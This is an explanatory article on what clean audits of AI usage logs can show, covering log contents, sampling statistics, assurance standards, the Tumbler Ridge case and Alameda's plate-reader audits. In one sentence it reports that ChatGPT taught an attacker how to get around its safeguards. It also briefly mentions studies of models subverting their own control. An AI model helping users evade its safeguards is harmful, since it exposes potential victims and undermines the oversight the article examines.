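# What a clean audit of AI usage logs can and cannot establish

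## How AI usage logs are audited

An AI usage log is a record of who used an AI system, when, and with what input and output, or whichever of these the operator kept. Auditors search these logs for misuse, meaning use that breaks a specific law, contract or usage policy. A finding is an instance of misuse that the auditor judges proven and serious enough to report. A clean audit is one that reports no findings. Companies, governments and police forces publish such results as evidence that people are using their systems properly.

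Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports a nearly clean result. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found requests that broke its election integrity policies in about 0.002% of them, which would be about five conversations. A count of zero could have meant that nobody tried to misuse Claude for election purposes that week, or that some people did and the review missed them. How confident a reader should be in the first explanation depends on what the log contained, who examined it and how.

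### What a usage log holds

Systems differ in what they log. A fairly full log would have the six parts below, and many logs lack at least one.

| Part of the log | What an auditor can learn from it | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which account made the request | The person behind a shared or stolen login |
| Time | When and how often the account was active | Any link between sessions that belong to one project |
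| Prompt | What the user asked for | The text itself, if the provider discards it |
| Output | What the system answered | What the user then did with the answer |
| Tool calls (actions the AI takes in other software, such as opening a file) | What the system did as well as what it wrote | Actions that only the other software records |
| Stated purpose | Why the user claimed to need the answer | Often the whole field, and usually any check that the reason was true |

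Losing the prompt and output damages an audit most. Many business customers want zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement the provider analyses prompts and responses and discards them. Nobody can go back to that text a month later, so a second, independent audit of the same records is impossible.

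Anthropic moved away from this arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5 and began keeping data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction separately and then deleting it is not enough. Some cases also involved stolen customer credentials, so an intruder's requests appeared under an innocent employee's name. Many customers in regulated industries found retention hard to accept. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a system that lets customers hold the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. Until Anthropic's new system is ready,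 eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, so a later audit of that period would have no stored conversations to read.

Some AI use is never logged. For example, an employee who pastes a confidential file into a personal account at home leaves nothing in the employer's records. Coverage is the share of actual use that is recorded and available to the auditor. An auditor cannot work out coverage from the log alone and has to estimate it from other sources, such as network traffic or interviews.

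The EU's AI Act will set minimum logging requirements for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. These systems must be able to automatically record, throughout their lifetime, events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in operation. The Act does not require a full transcript of every exchange. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers and the organisations that deploy high-risk systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

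These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses that the Act lists, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, the records an auditor can find depend mostly on contracts, other laws and what the operator chose to keep.

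### Who examines the log

The AI provider sees the widest range of activity. It can compare traffic across accounts and customers, so it can notice one person using ten logins. But it usually knows little about the setting. If a bank employee asks Claude to summarise a client's file, Anthropic cannot tell from the request whether the employee had a legitimate reason to open it. Contracts further limit what the provider sees. Under the customer-held arrangement, flags go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them.

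Unlike the provider, the organisation using the system knows its staff, their duties and their permissions, and it can question them. But it sees only its own accounts, and it may not welcome what it finds. Large organisations try to manage this conflict of interest through internal audit, a function that reports directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) class logs as technical information, along with code and monitoring systems. They conclude that access to such material improves assurance but raises the risk of leaks. They also note that in-house teams may face more doubts about their independence than outside firms do.

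An outside auditor has no stake in the result but sees only what the company provides. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most third-party assessments of AI still relied on public information and publicly accessible products, which do not include usage logs. Brundage and colleagues argue for audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", partly because self-assessment by companies has a poor record in other industries.

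In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic (2026) let outside research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each study roughly 250,000 conversations through its analysis tool, Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the tool sorts the answers into categories. The researchers saw the categories and percentages but not the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong category, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

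The pilot was social research rather than a search for misuse, but some of the categories revealed violations of Anthropic's policies. Anthropic shared most of these categories with the researchers. It altered or removed the ones that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. These changes affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. The precaution was reasonable, but it meant that the company under study decided which violations outsiders could read about in full.

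### Outside auditing in late 2026

Outside auditing of AI companies is growing quickly, but most of it concerns how models behave. The broadest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges that six companies signed in September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet that pledge without anyone checking what its customers do. The pledges are also voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no binding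 deadline to finish their work.

Two companies have gone further and let assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The customer data category would matter a great deal in an audit of usage logs, because the logs consist of customer data.

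OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Neither project audits customers' usage.

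Critics think the assessors have too little access even for these purposes. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

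Some of the access that companies now give auditors voluntarily may become a legal obligation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this shift for non-public information and cites SB 315, an Illinois bill that the state's governor has signed.

### From the rule to the report

Suppose a hospital's staff use an AI assistant that can open patient records. The hospital audits the assistant's logs to find out whether anyone has been using it to snoop.

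An auditor starts with a rule that defines what counts as misuse. In a hospital, for example, the rule might be that staff may use the AI assistant to open a patient's record only if they are treating that patient. An audit against this rule does not test for other kinds of misuse, such as a doctor asking the assistant to write an offensive poem, so a clean result does not rule them out.

The next step is to define the population, which is all the records the conclusion is meant to cover. The hospital might choose every session between January and June. It also has to choose whether to count sessions or users. A nurse who looks up one neighbour a month appears as six unremarkable sessions, but the pattern might stand out if the hospital counts by user. At this stage a careful auditor also tests whether the log is complete. Gomez and colleagues list this as a strength of auditing the systems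 around a model, because such an audit can reveal whether logging captures the relevant interactions in live operation.

The hospital has far too many sessions to read, so the auditor selects some. A random sample lets the auditor draw conclusions about all the sessions. Picking suspicious cases, such as lookups at three in the morning or of patients who share the user's surname, usually turns up more misuse per hour of work but supports weaker claims about the sessions left out. In many audits, an automated filter examines every session and people review only the sessions it flags. In the customer-held arrangement described above, Anthropic runs the filter, and the customer's staff confirm real misuse and clear false alarms.

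Then someone reviews the selected records. In the hospital, the reviewer needs the duty roster and the appointment book as well as the log to tell a snooping nurse from one covering a colleague's shift. Sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer or filter recognises misuse when examining a record that contains it.

Last, the auditor decides what to report. Some cases will be ambiguous, some will look too minor, and the hospital may persuade the auditor to drop others. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a report state its scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and its level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the audit can support. They also recommend stating the conditions under which the conclusions lapse, because AI systems change so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If the hospital's assistant gains access to a new database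 in July, the January-to-June result does not cover that change.

### Four steps between misuse and a finding

An act of misuse becomes a finding only if the system records it, the auditor selects that record, the reviewer recognises the misuse and the auditor reports it. The chance of getting through all four steps is the product of four conditional chances, where the upright bar means "given":

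P(finding) = P(recorded) × P(selected | recorded) × P(recognised | recorded, selected) × P(reported | recorded, selected, recognised)

Suppose that 90% of the hospital's snooping leaves a usable record, the auditor examines 10% of records, the reviewer recognises half of the snooping in them, and 80% of recognised cases reach the report. Out of 1,000 acts of snooping, one would expect 900 to leave a usable record, 90 to be selected, 45 to be recognised and 36 (3.6%) to reach the report, which would omit the other 964.

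That figure applies to a single act. An audit's detection probability is the chance that it reports at least one finding if a stated amount of misuse took place, and it rises with the number of acts. An audit like this one would usually find nothing at a hospital with three acts of snooping, but it would very likely report at least one finding at a hospital with 1,000, provided the acts were fairly independent of one another.

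The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so raising the smallest factor can help the most. Perfect record-keeping at the hospital would raise the 3.6% only to 4%, while doubling the share of records examined would raise it to 7.2%. Examining every record would raise it only to 36%, partly because the reviewer would still miss half of what was there. If an auditor announces that it examined every log, readers therefore know only one of the four factors.

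The chance of success at each step of an audit has to be conditional on the earlier steps, because the steps are not independent. For example, a nurse who borrows a colleague's login makes the record harder to both trace and interpret. Detection rates averaged over careless offenders will overstate the chance of catching careful ones.

The four steps help in judging Anthropic's election figure of 0.002%, or five of 250,000 conversations. If the company drew those conversations at random, leaving others out does not bias the figure, but errors in recognising violations could. Anthropic used its Insights tool for this analysis, so the labels came from Claude. If Claude recognised only half of the violations, the true share would be about 0.004%, or ten conversations, which is still very few. False positives matter just as much at rates this low. If Claude wrongly labelled one innocent conversation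 in 50,000 as a violation, those errors alone would account for all five.

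## What counts as a finding

The last two of those four steps, recognising misuse and reporting it, depend on definitions as well as evidence. Suppose the hospital's AI assistant handled 20,000 sessions between January and June. A filter checked all of them, and staff reviewed the ones it flagged.

| Stage | Sessions left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | The filter saw nothing unusual in 19,400 sessions |
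| Reviewed | 500 | Staff ran out of time and closed the 100 lowest-scoring alerts unread |
| Judged a violation | 80 | The employee had a good reason, or the reviewer could not prove otherwise |
| Judged serious | 15 | The employee looked once, and a warning seemed enough |
| Disclosed | 0 | The hospital publishes only cases in which patient information left the building |

The hospital could truthfully announce, based on these records, that it found no leak of patient information. A critic could report just as truthfully that staff broke the access rule 80 times, or that the filter raised 600 alerts. The figure of 600 would mislead readers because reviewers cleared 420 of the 500 sessions they read. The hospital's announcement would also mislead readers who took it to mean that nobody had snooped.

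The count of 80 violations depends on the access rule. If the rule allowed any work-related purpose, not just treatment, a ward manager who opened records to plan beds would no longer be in violation. And if one receptionist committed 70 of the violations and ten colleagues committed one each, the hospital could report either 80 violations or 11 offenders.

AI companies sort suspicious records in a similar way. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process for violent content in ChatGPT. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, judge it a violation or escalate it. A violation can lead to a ban, which the user may appeal. A small share of cases is investigated further, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations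 indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), OpenAI then confirmed that in June 2025 it had banned an account linked to the attacker. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided against it.

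The account had reached the third stage, a confirmed violation. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether it warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI concluded that it broke the policy but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

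Some OpenAI employees disagreed. The Next Web (2026), drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. The reviewers saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", and some recommended contacting the police. OpenAI told the radio station 1130 NewsRadio that its threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The two phrases are almost the same, so the disagreement was probably more about whether these conversations met the threshold than about how it was worded.

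An auditor who counted policy violations would have recorded this account as a finding, but one who counted credible threats and accepted the company's view of what was credible would not have.

OpenAI has given two main reasons for its caution. O'Leary wrote that the company has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who use its tools responsibly. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page critical of the company by the law firm Edelson, says OpenAI also told The Globe and Mail that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

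British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegations that the review team recommended a referral, that leadership refused, and that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these claims, and the last one depends on what the police would have done with the information.

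Outsiders also struggle to judge how alarming the conversations were, because OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history. An American journalist later revealed some of it. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes the journalist's discovery that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. British Columbia's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

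OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, the broadcaster DW reported. The company had also loosened its criteria. In a letter dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary explained that a case can now qualify even if the user never discusses a target, a means or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025, although the same conversations fell below its threshold at the time.

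Work on the new criteria had begun several months before the letter, and so before the attack. O'Leary doesn't mention OpenAI re-examining the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. When a company changes its definition of a serious case, it has to review its old decisions if it wants the new definition to apply to them.

The ban also failed, because the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised to strengthen that system, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds in the automated filters.

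In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no total for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or outcome, and no number of conversations behind the referrals. Bot Mutiny (2026) notes in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* that it also gave no count of banned accounts. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's looser referral criteria led to more referrals, or how many cases nearly met them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including particular figures.

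### The case for a high threshold

A lower threshold would send the police to more innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning violence. With a low threshold, the company refers 90 of the 100 and one in 10,000 of the other users. That makes about 10,090 referrals, of which fewer than 1% concern a real plan. With a high threshold, it refers 50 of the 100 and one in a million of the others. That makes about 150 referrals, of which a third concern a real plan.

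The low threshold catches 40 more people who are planning violence, but it also leads to about 9,900 more false accusations. If each case needs two hours of investigation, the low threshold takes about 20,000 hours and the high one about 300. Investigators who have to get through thousands of weak cases may give less attention to the strong ones.

A referral can seriously harm the person it concerns. Rijo describes a case that OpenAI cites as evidence that its referrals help disrupt violent plots. OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies. Queries alone are a poor basis for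 deciding whether the referral saved a child's life or put a man in jail for things he never meant to do.

A lower threshold for human review reduces privacy even when nobody calls the police, because employees read more private conversations, including those of novelists, frightened people and teenagers making dark jokes.

These are good reasons to be slow to accuse a person, but they do not justify withholding totals. A company can refer very few users to the police and still publish how many accounts it flagged, reviewed, banned and escalated. It would accuse nobody by publishing those counts, and readers could see at which stage cases were dropped.

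### Materiality

Professional auditors have their own threshold for seriousness, called materiality. They usually treat an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people relying on the report. An auditor can know about smaller errors and still give a clean opinion.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results, so an audit of AI usage logs could follow it. It defines a misstatement as a difference between the information presented and what proper measurement against the chosen criteria would give. Misstatements can be intentional or accidental, and they include omissions.

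In the hospital example, the information might be a statement by management that staff followed the access rule. The 80 known violations are 0.4% of the 20,000 sessions. If the auditor treats anything below 1% as immaterial, the auditor can report that the hospital complies "in all material respects". A reader who isn't told the threshold cannot tell whether the auditor knew of no violations or of 199.

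A percentage is also a poor guide to harm. One session in which a manager reads an employee's psychiatric notes may matter more than 50 in which nurses look up the wrong ward. Auditors therefore consider the nature of an error as well as its size, and whether small errors add up to a large one. Both judgements are open to dispute. US officials, for example, argued over which errors in surveillance applications were material.

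### Reasonable and limited assurance

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can give either reasonable or limited assurance. The two differ in engagement risk, the risk of reaching an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to "an acceptably low level" and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything came up that suggested a material misstatement. The standard sets no figure, such as 5%, for either level of risk and leaves both to professional judgement.

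For limited assurance, the IAASB still requires enough work to raise the reader's confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The US equivalent for company accounts is a review of financial statements. VSCPA (2024), a Virginia accountants' society, says this review consists mainly of inquiries and analytical procedures, which compare figures with what the auditor would expect.

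At the hospital, an auditor seeking limited assurance might interview the privacy officer, read the access policy and compare the number of lookups per nurse across wards. If one ward had three times as many as the others, the auditor would ask why. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also test the log for completeness and check a sample of sessions against the duty roster. A nurse who looked up one neighbour a month would barely change the ward's average, but one of those lookups might turn up in the sample.

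US attestation standards divide this work into separate services, which O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements* lists by section number. An examination (sections 205 and 206) gives reasonable assurance, and a review (section 210) gives limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement (section 215), the client and the accountant agree in advance on what the accountant will check.

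This last service offers the reader much less than its name may suggest. The hospital could pay a firm to compare 200 sessions with the duty roster and report any mismatches. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, a standard from the regulator of US public-company auditors, the firm would report what it found without giving an opinion or stating that nothing else came to its attention. The parties who agreed to the procedures, not the firm, are responsible for whether those procedures were sufficient. A press release that described this work as an independent audit with no exceptions would overstate what the firm had reported.

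ISAE 3000 also requires auditors who cannot get enough evidence to decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw, if a conclusion with stated exceptions would not be enough. A hospital that had deleted half its logs should therefore not receive a clean opinion on all of them. A company that reviews itself has no such duty unless it has adopted a standard that imposes one.

### What the common phrases mean

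Clean reports tend to use one of four phrases, which carry different amounts of information.

| Phrase | What the writer asserts | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of misuse" | The writer saw nothing that they count as evidence | Nobody looked hard, or the relevant logs no longer exist |
| "No violation identified" | Someone checked records against a rule and confirmed no breach | Some cases stayed unproven, or the rule allowed harmful use |
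| "Nothing came to our attention" | Limited work gave no reason to believe the information was materially misstated | Fuller work would have uncovered a serious problem |
| "Complies in all material respects" | The auditor did enough work to give a positive opinion | The auditor knew of smaller violations, or missed a large one |

"No evidence of misuse" is the hardest conclusion to interpret because no standard sets how much investigation it requires, so it can follow a year of work or a single afternoon. A company may also have to change that conclusion when new evidence emerges, as Microsoft did in 2025 over the Israeli military's use of its services.

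The phrase "nothing came to our attention" often means more than its evasive tone suggests. An accountant who uses it under ISAE 3000 must plan meaningful work and describe the basis for the conclusion. In a company's blog post, though, it may mean only that nobody complained.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants' standards do not specify what access an auditor needs inside an AI company. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to fill this gap. The levels apply to audits of a company's overall safety and security, which cover customers' misuse of its models among other risks.

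| Level | Duration | Typical access | Deception by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Cannot detect intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of systems, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | Can detect cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud or long-running concealment |
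| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, internal safety communications, authority to examine any decision | Can detect most concealment, but not collusion among several parties or compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Can detect determined deception, except by completely new methods |

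At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. When auditing usage logs, they would probably accept the company's word that the records were complete and that reviewers had followed the policy. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

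Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They considered only AAL-1 achievable at the time, but expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

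The levels measure how well an audit withstands deception by the company, not by its users. An honest company can open every record to an AAL-4 auditor and still not know that a customer has hidden misuse behind ordinary-looking requests.

For the Tumbler Ridge account, the important difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor in the summer of 2025 could have read OpenAI's referral policy, interviewed a few senior people and never heard of the case. AAL-2 methods include interviewing staff from several departments and reading escalation logs to compare practice with policy. An auditor who did that might have learned that a dozen employees had reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police. The auditor would then have had to decide whether the company's choice to ban the account without referring it to the police was a finding.

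## What zero findings in a random sample imply

If reviewers find no misuse in a random sample of a usage log, the auditor can calculate an upper limit on how much misuse the whole log contains. We assume for now that reviewers recognise all the misuse they see. Real reviewers miss some, so the true limit is higher.

### The rule of three

Let p be the prevalence of misuse, here the share of sessions that involve it. A session picked at random is free of misuse with probability 1 − p. If the auditor picks n sessions independently, the chance that all of them are free of misuse is

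P(clean sample) = (1 − p)^n

If 1% of sessions involve misuse, a random sample of 100 sessions has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 has only a 5% chance.

An auditor with a clean sample has to work backwards, from the result to the prevalence. The usual method is to find the value of p at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

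p ≈ 3/n

When a random sample of n records yields zero findings, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 99% limit is about 4.6/n.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If prevalence is above the limit, a random sample comes out clean less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that prevalence is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely misuse was before the audit.

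Suppose a company has a log of 10 million sessions, and an auditor reads 3,000 of them at random and finds no misuse. The 95% upper limit on the misuse rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This is good evidence against a widespread problem, because if one session in 500 involved misuse, a sample this size would be clean only about 0.2% of the time. But a clean sample is still compatible with 10,000 sessions of misuse, which is 0.1% of the log. The sample also had only a 0.03% chance of including any one particular session, such as one in which an employee copied the whole customer database.

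The size of the log hardly affects the upper limit on the rate. A clean sample of 3,000 sessions gives a limit of 0.1% whether the log holds 10 million sessions or 10 billion, but 0.1% of the larger log is 10 million sessions.

### The exact version for a finite log

The formula (1 − p)^n treats each pick as independent, as if the auditor could draw the same session twice. An auditor who never reads a session twice learns slightly more from each one, and the difference matters once the sample is a large part of the log. If the log holds N sessions, of which K involve misuse, the exact chance is

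P(clean sample) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The 95% limit is the largest K for which this chance is still at least 5%.

When K is small compared with N, the exact chance that the sample misses all K misused sessions is close to (1 − n/N)^K, because each one is left out with probability 1 − n/N. For small samples, the limit on the number of misused sessions is therefore about 3 divided by the share of the log that the auditor read.

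| Sessions read, out of 10 million | Misused sessions that a clean result still allows | Chance of reading one particular session |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 295,000 | 0.001% |
| 3,000 | about 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 98 | 3% |
| 5 million | 4 | 50% |

If only one session in the log involves misuse, the auditor has to read 95% of the log to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### Ten searches in Alameda

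Police in Alameda, California, use cameras that record the number plates of passing cars, and officers can search the stored records. The department's policy, *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (2023), requires a yearly audit of "at least ten" randomly selected searches by its employees. The auditor checks each search against the policy, which bans personal use, harassment and immigration enforcement, and requires a supervisor's approval and a stated purpose.

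The policy does not tie sample size to the number of searches. A local blog post, The Morning Bun's *Auditing access to "cloud-based" automated license plate readers is hard* (2026), reports that staff audited 10 of 1,637 searches for 2024 and 10 of 10,413 for 2025.

If all ten of the 2025 searches were proper, the 95% limit on improper searches would be 26%, or about 2,700 searches. (The rule of three gives 30%, because it is only a rough guide for samples this small.) Now suppose that one officer made 300 improper searches that year, nearly one a day. Those would be 2.9% of the total, and the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be

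1 − (1 − 0.029)^10 ≈ 25%

The audit would miss the officer with 300 searches three times out of four. An officer who looked up a former partner three times would have a 0.3% chance of appearing in the sample. The department could raise its chance of catching the first officer to 95% by auditing about 100 searches. To have the same chance of catching the second, it would have to audit about 6,600, almost two thirds of the log.

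The Morning Bun calls the audit a good-faith effort but "ceremonial", and objects that the sampled share shrank as searches grew more than sixfold. The objection is wrong about the overall rate of improper searches, because finding none in a sample of ten limits that rate to about 26% in either year. But it is right about individual officers, since the chance of catching one who made 300 improper searches fell from 87% to 25%. The total number of improper searches that could go unnoticed also rose, from about 420 to about 2,700.

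A sample of ten searches is enough for some purposes. The Morning Bun suggests that the department mainly wants to know whether officers document their searches properly. If half of the searches lacked a case number, a random sample of ten would almost certainly include at least one of them.

The audit also covers only searches by the department's own employees. According to The Morning Bun's *Can City of Alameda trust Flock Safety?* (2026), the department reported for 2025 that 14 outside agencies had accessed or received its camera data. A clean sample of employees' searches puts no upper limit on how often those agencies may have misused the data.

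### How many records are enough

An auditor who knows how common a problem would have to be to matter can choose the sample size in advance. If d is the detection probability the auditor wants, solving the first formula for n gives

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published figures of this kind for a different sort of audit. They want independent auditors to question staff at AI companies about work that AI largely wrote, to check that somebody responsible understands it. A failure is a piece of work that nobody can adequately explain. The first three rows below are their figures, and the last applies the same formula to a much rarer problem.

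| Share of cases that would fail | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits per quarter to be a modest budget, and a single failure would trigger closer scrutiny. A small sample suits their purpose because they are looking for a systematic loss of understanding, which would show up in a large share of the work. Misuse of an AI system may be confined to a few people, and halving the prevalence roughly doubles the required sample. For rarer failures, Bodkin and colleagues recommend using signs of risk to choose what to audit.

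These figures assume that the auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. If one rushed team produced most of the failures, auditing 17 pieces of work from three teams would reveal less than auditing 17 from across the company.

### Sampling sessions or sampling users

An auditor of usage logs faces the same problem when choosing what to sample. The hospital from earlier logged 20,000 sessions between January and June. Suppose it has 400 staff with 50 sessions each, including four nurses who each look up a neighbour once a month, for a total of 24 snooping sessions. The auditor has time to read 1,000 sessions, and can either pick them individually from the whole log or pick 20 staff and read all their sessions.

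| | 1,000 random sessions | All sessions of 20 random staff |
|---|---|---|
| Staff whose sessions the auditor sees | about 370 | 20 |
| Chance of catching a snooper if one session is enough to reveal it | 71% | 19% |
| Chance of catching a snooper if it takes three of that person's snooping sessions | 0.9% | 19% |

Sampling sessions detects snooping much better when a single session is enough to reveal it, for example because the nurse and the neighbour share an address. It detects snooping very poorly when each lookup seems routine and only the repetition is suspicious, because the sample will rarely include three of the same nurse's six lookups.

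The two clean results also support different claims. If the 1,000 random sessions are clean, the 95% upper limit is 58 sessions with snooping out of 20,000, which could involve two people or 58. If the 20 staff are clean, the 95% upper limit is 54 of the 400 staff, but this doesn't directly limit how many sessions each of them misused. A report that gives a limit without saying whether it counts sessions or staff can therefore be very misleading.

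An auditor who reads 1,000 sessions from 20 people cannot put n = 1,000 into the rule of three. Sessions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the fiftieth session from an honest nurse adds little to the first 49. Statisticians call this clustering and correct for it by dividing the sample size by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of sessions read per person, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's sessions are. ρ is 0 if one person's sessions are no more alike than sessions by different people, and 1 if each person either always misuses the system or never does. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 sessions are equivalent to about 170 independent ones, and the limit on prevalence rises from 0.3% to 1.8%. With ρ = 1, the 1,000 sessions are equivalent to 20 independent ones.

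A clean sample contains no misuse, so the auditor cannot use it to estimate how clustered misuse is. The auditor has to base ρ on past cases or a cautious guess. An auditor who picks sessions individually at random does not need the correction. The Alameda calculation gives the same 25% whether one officer made all 300 improper searches or 300 officers made one each.

### Looking harder where the risk is higher

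A simple random sample is equally likely to include any session, although some sessions could do far more damage than others. Suppose 10,000 of the company's 10 million sessions belong to administrators who can export the customer database. A random sample of 3,000 would include about three of those sessions.

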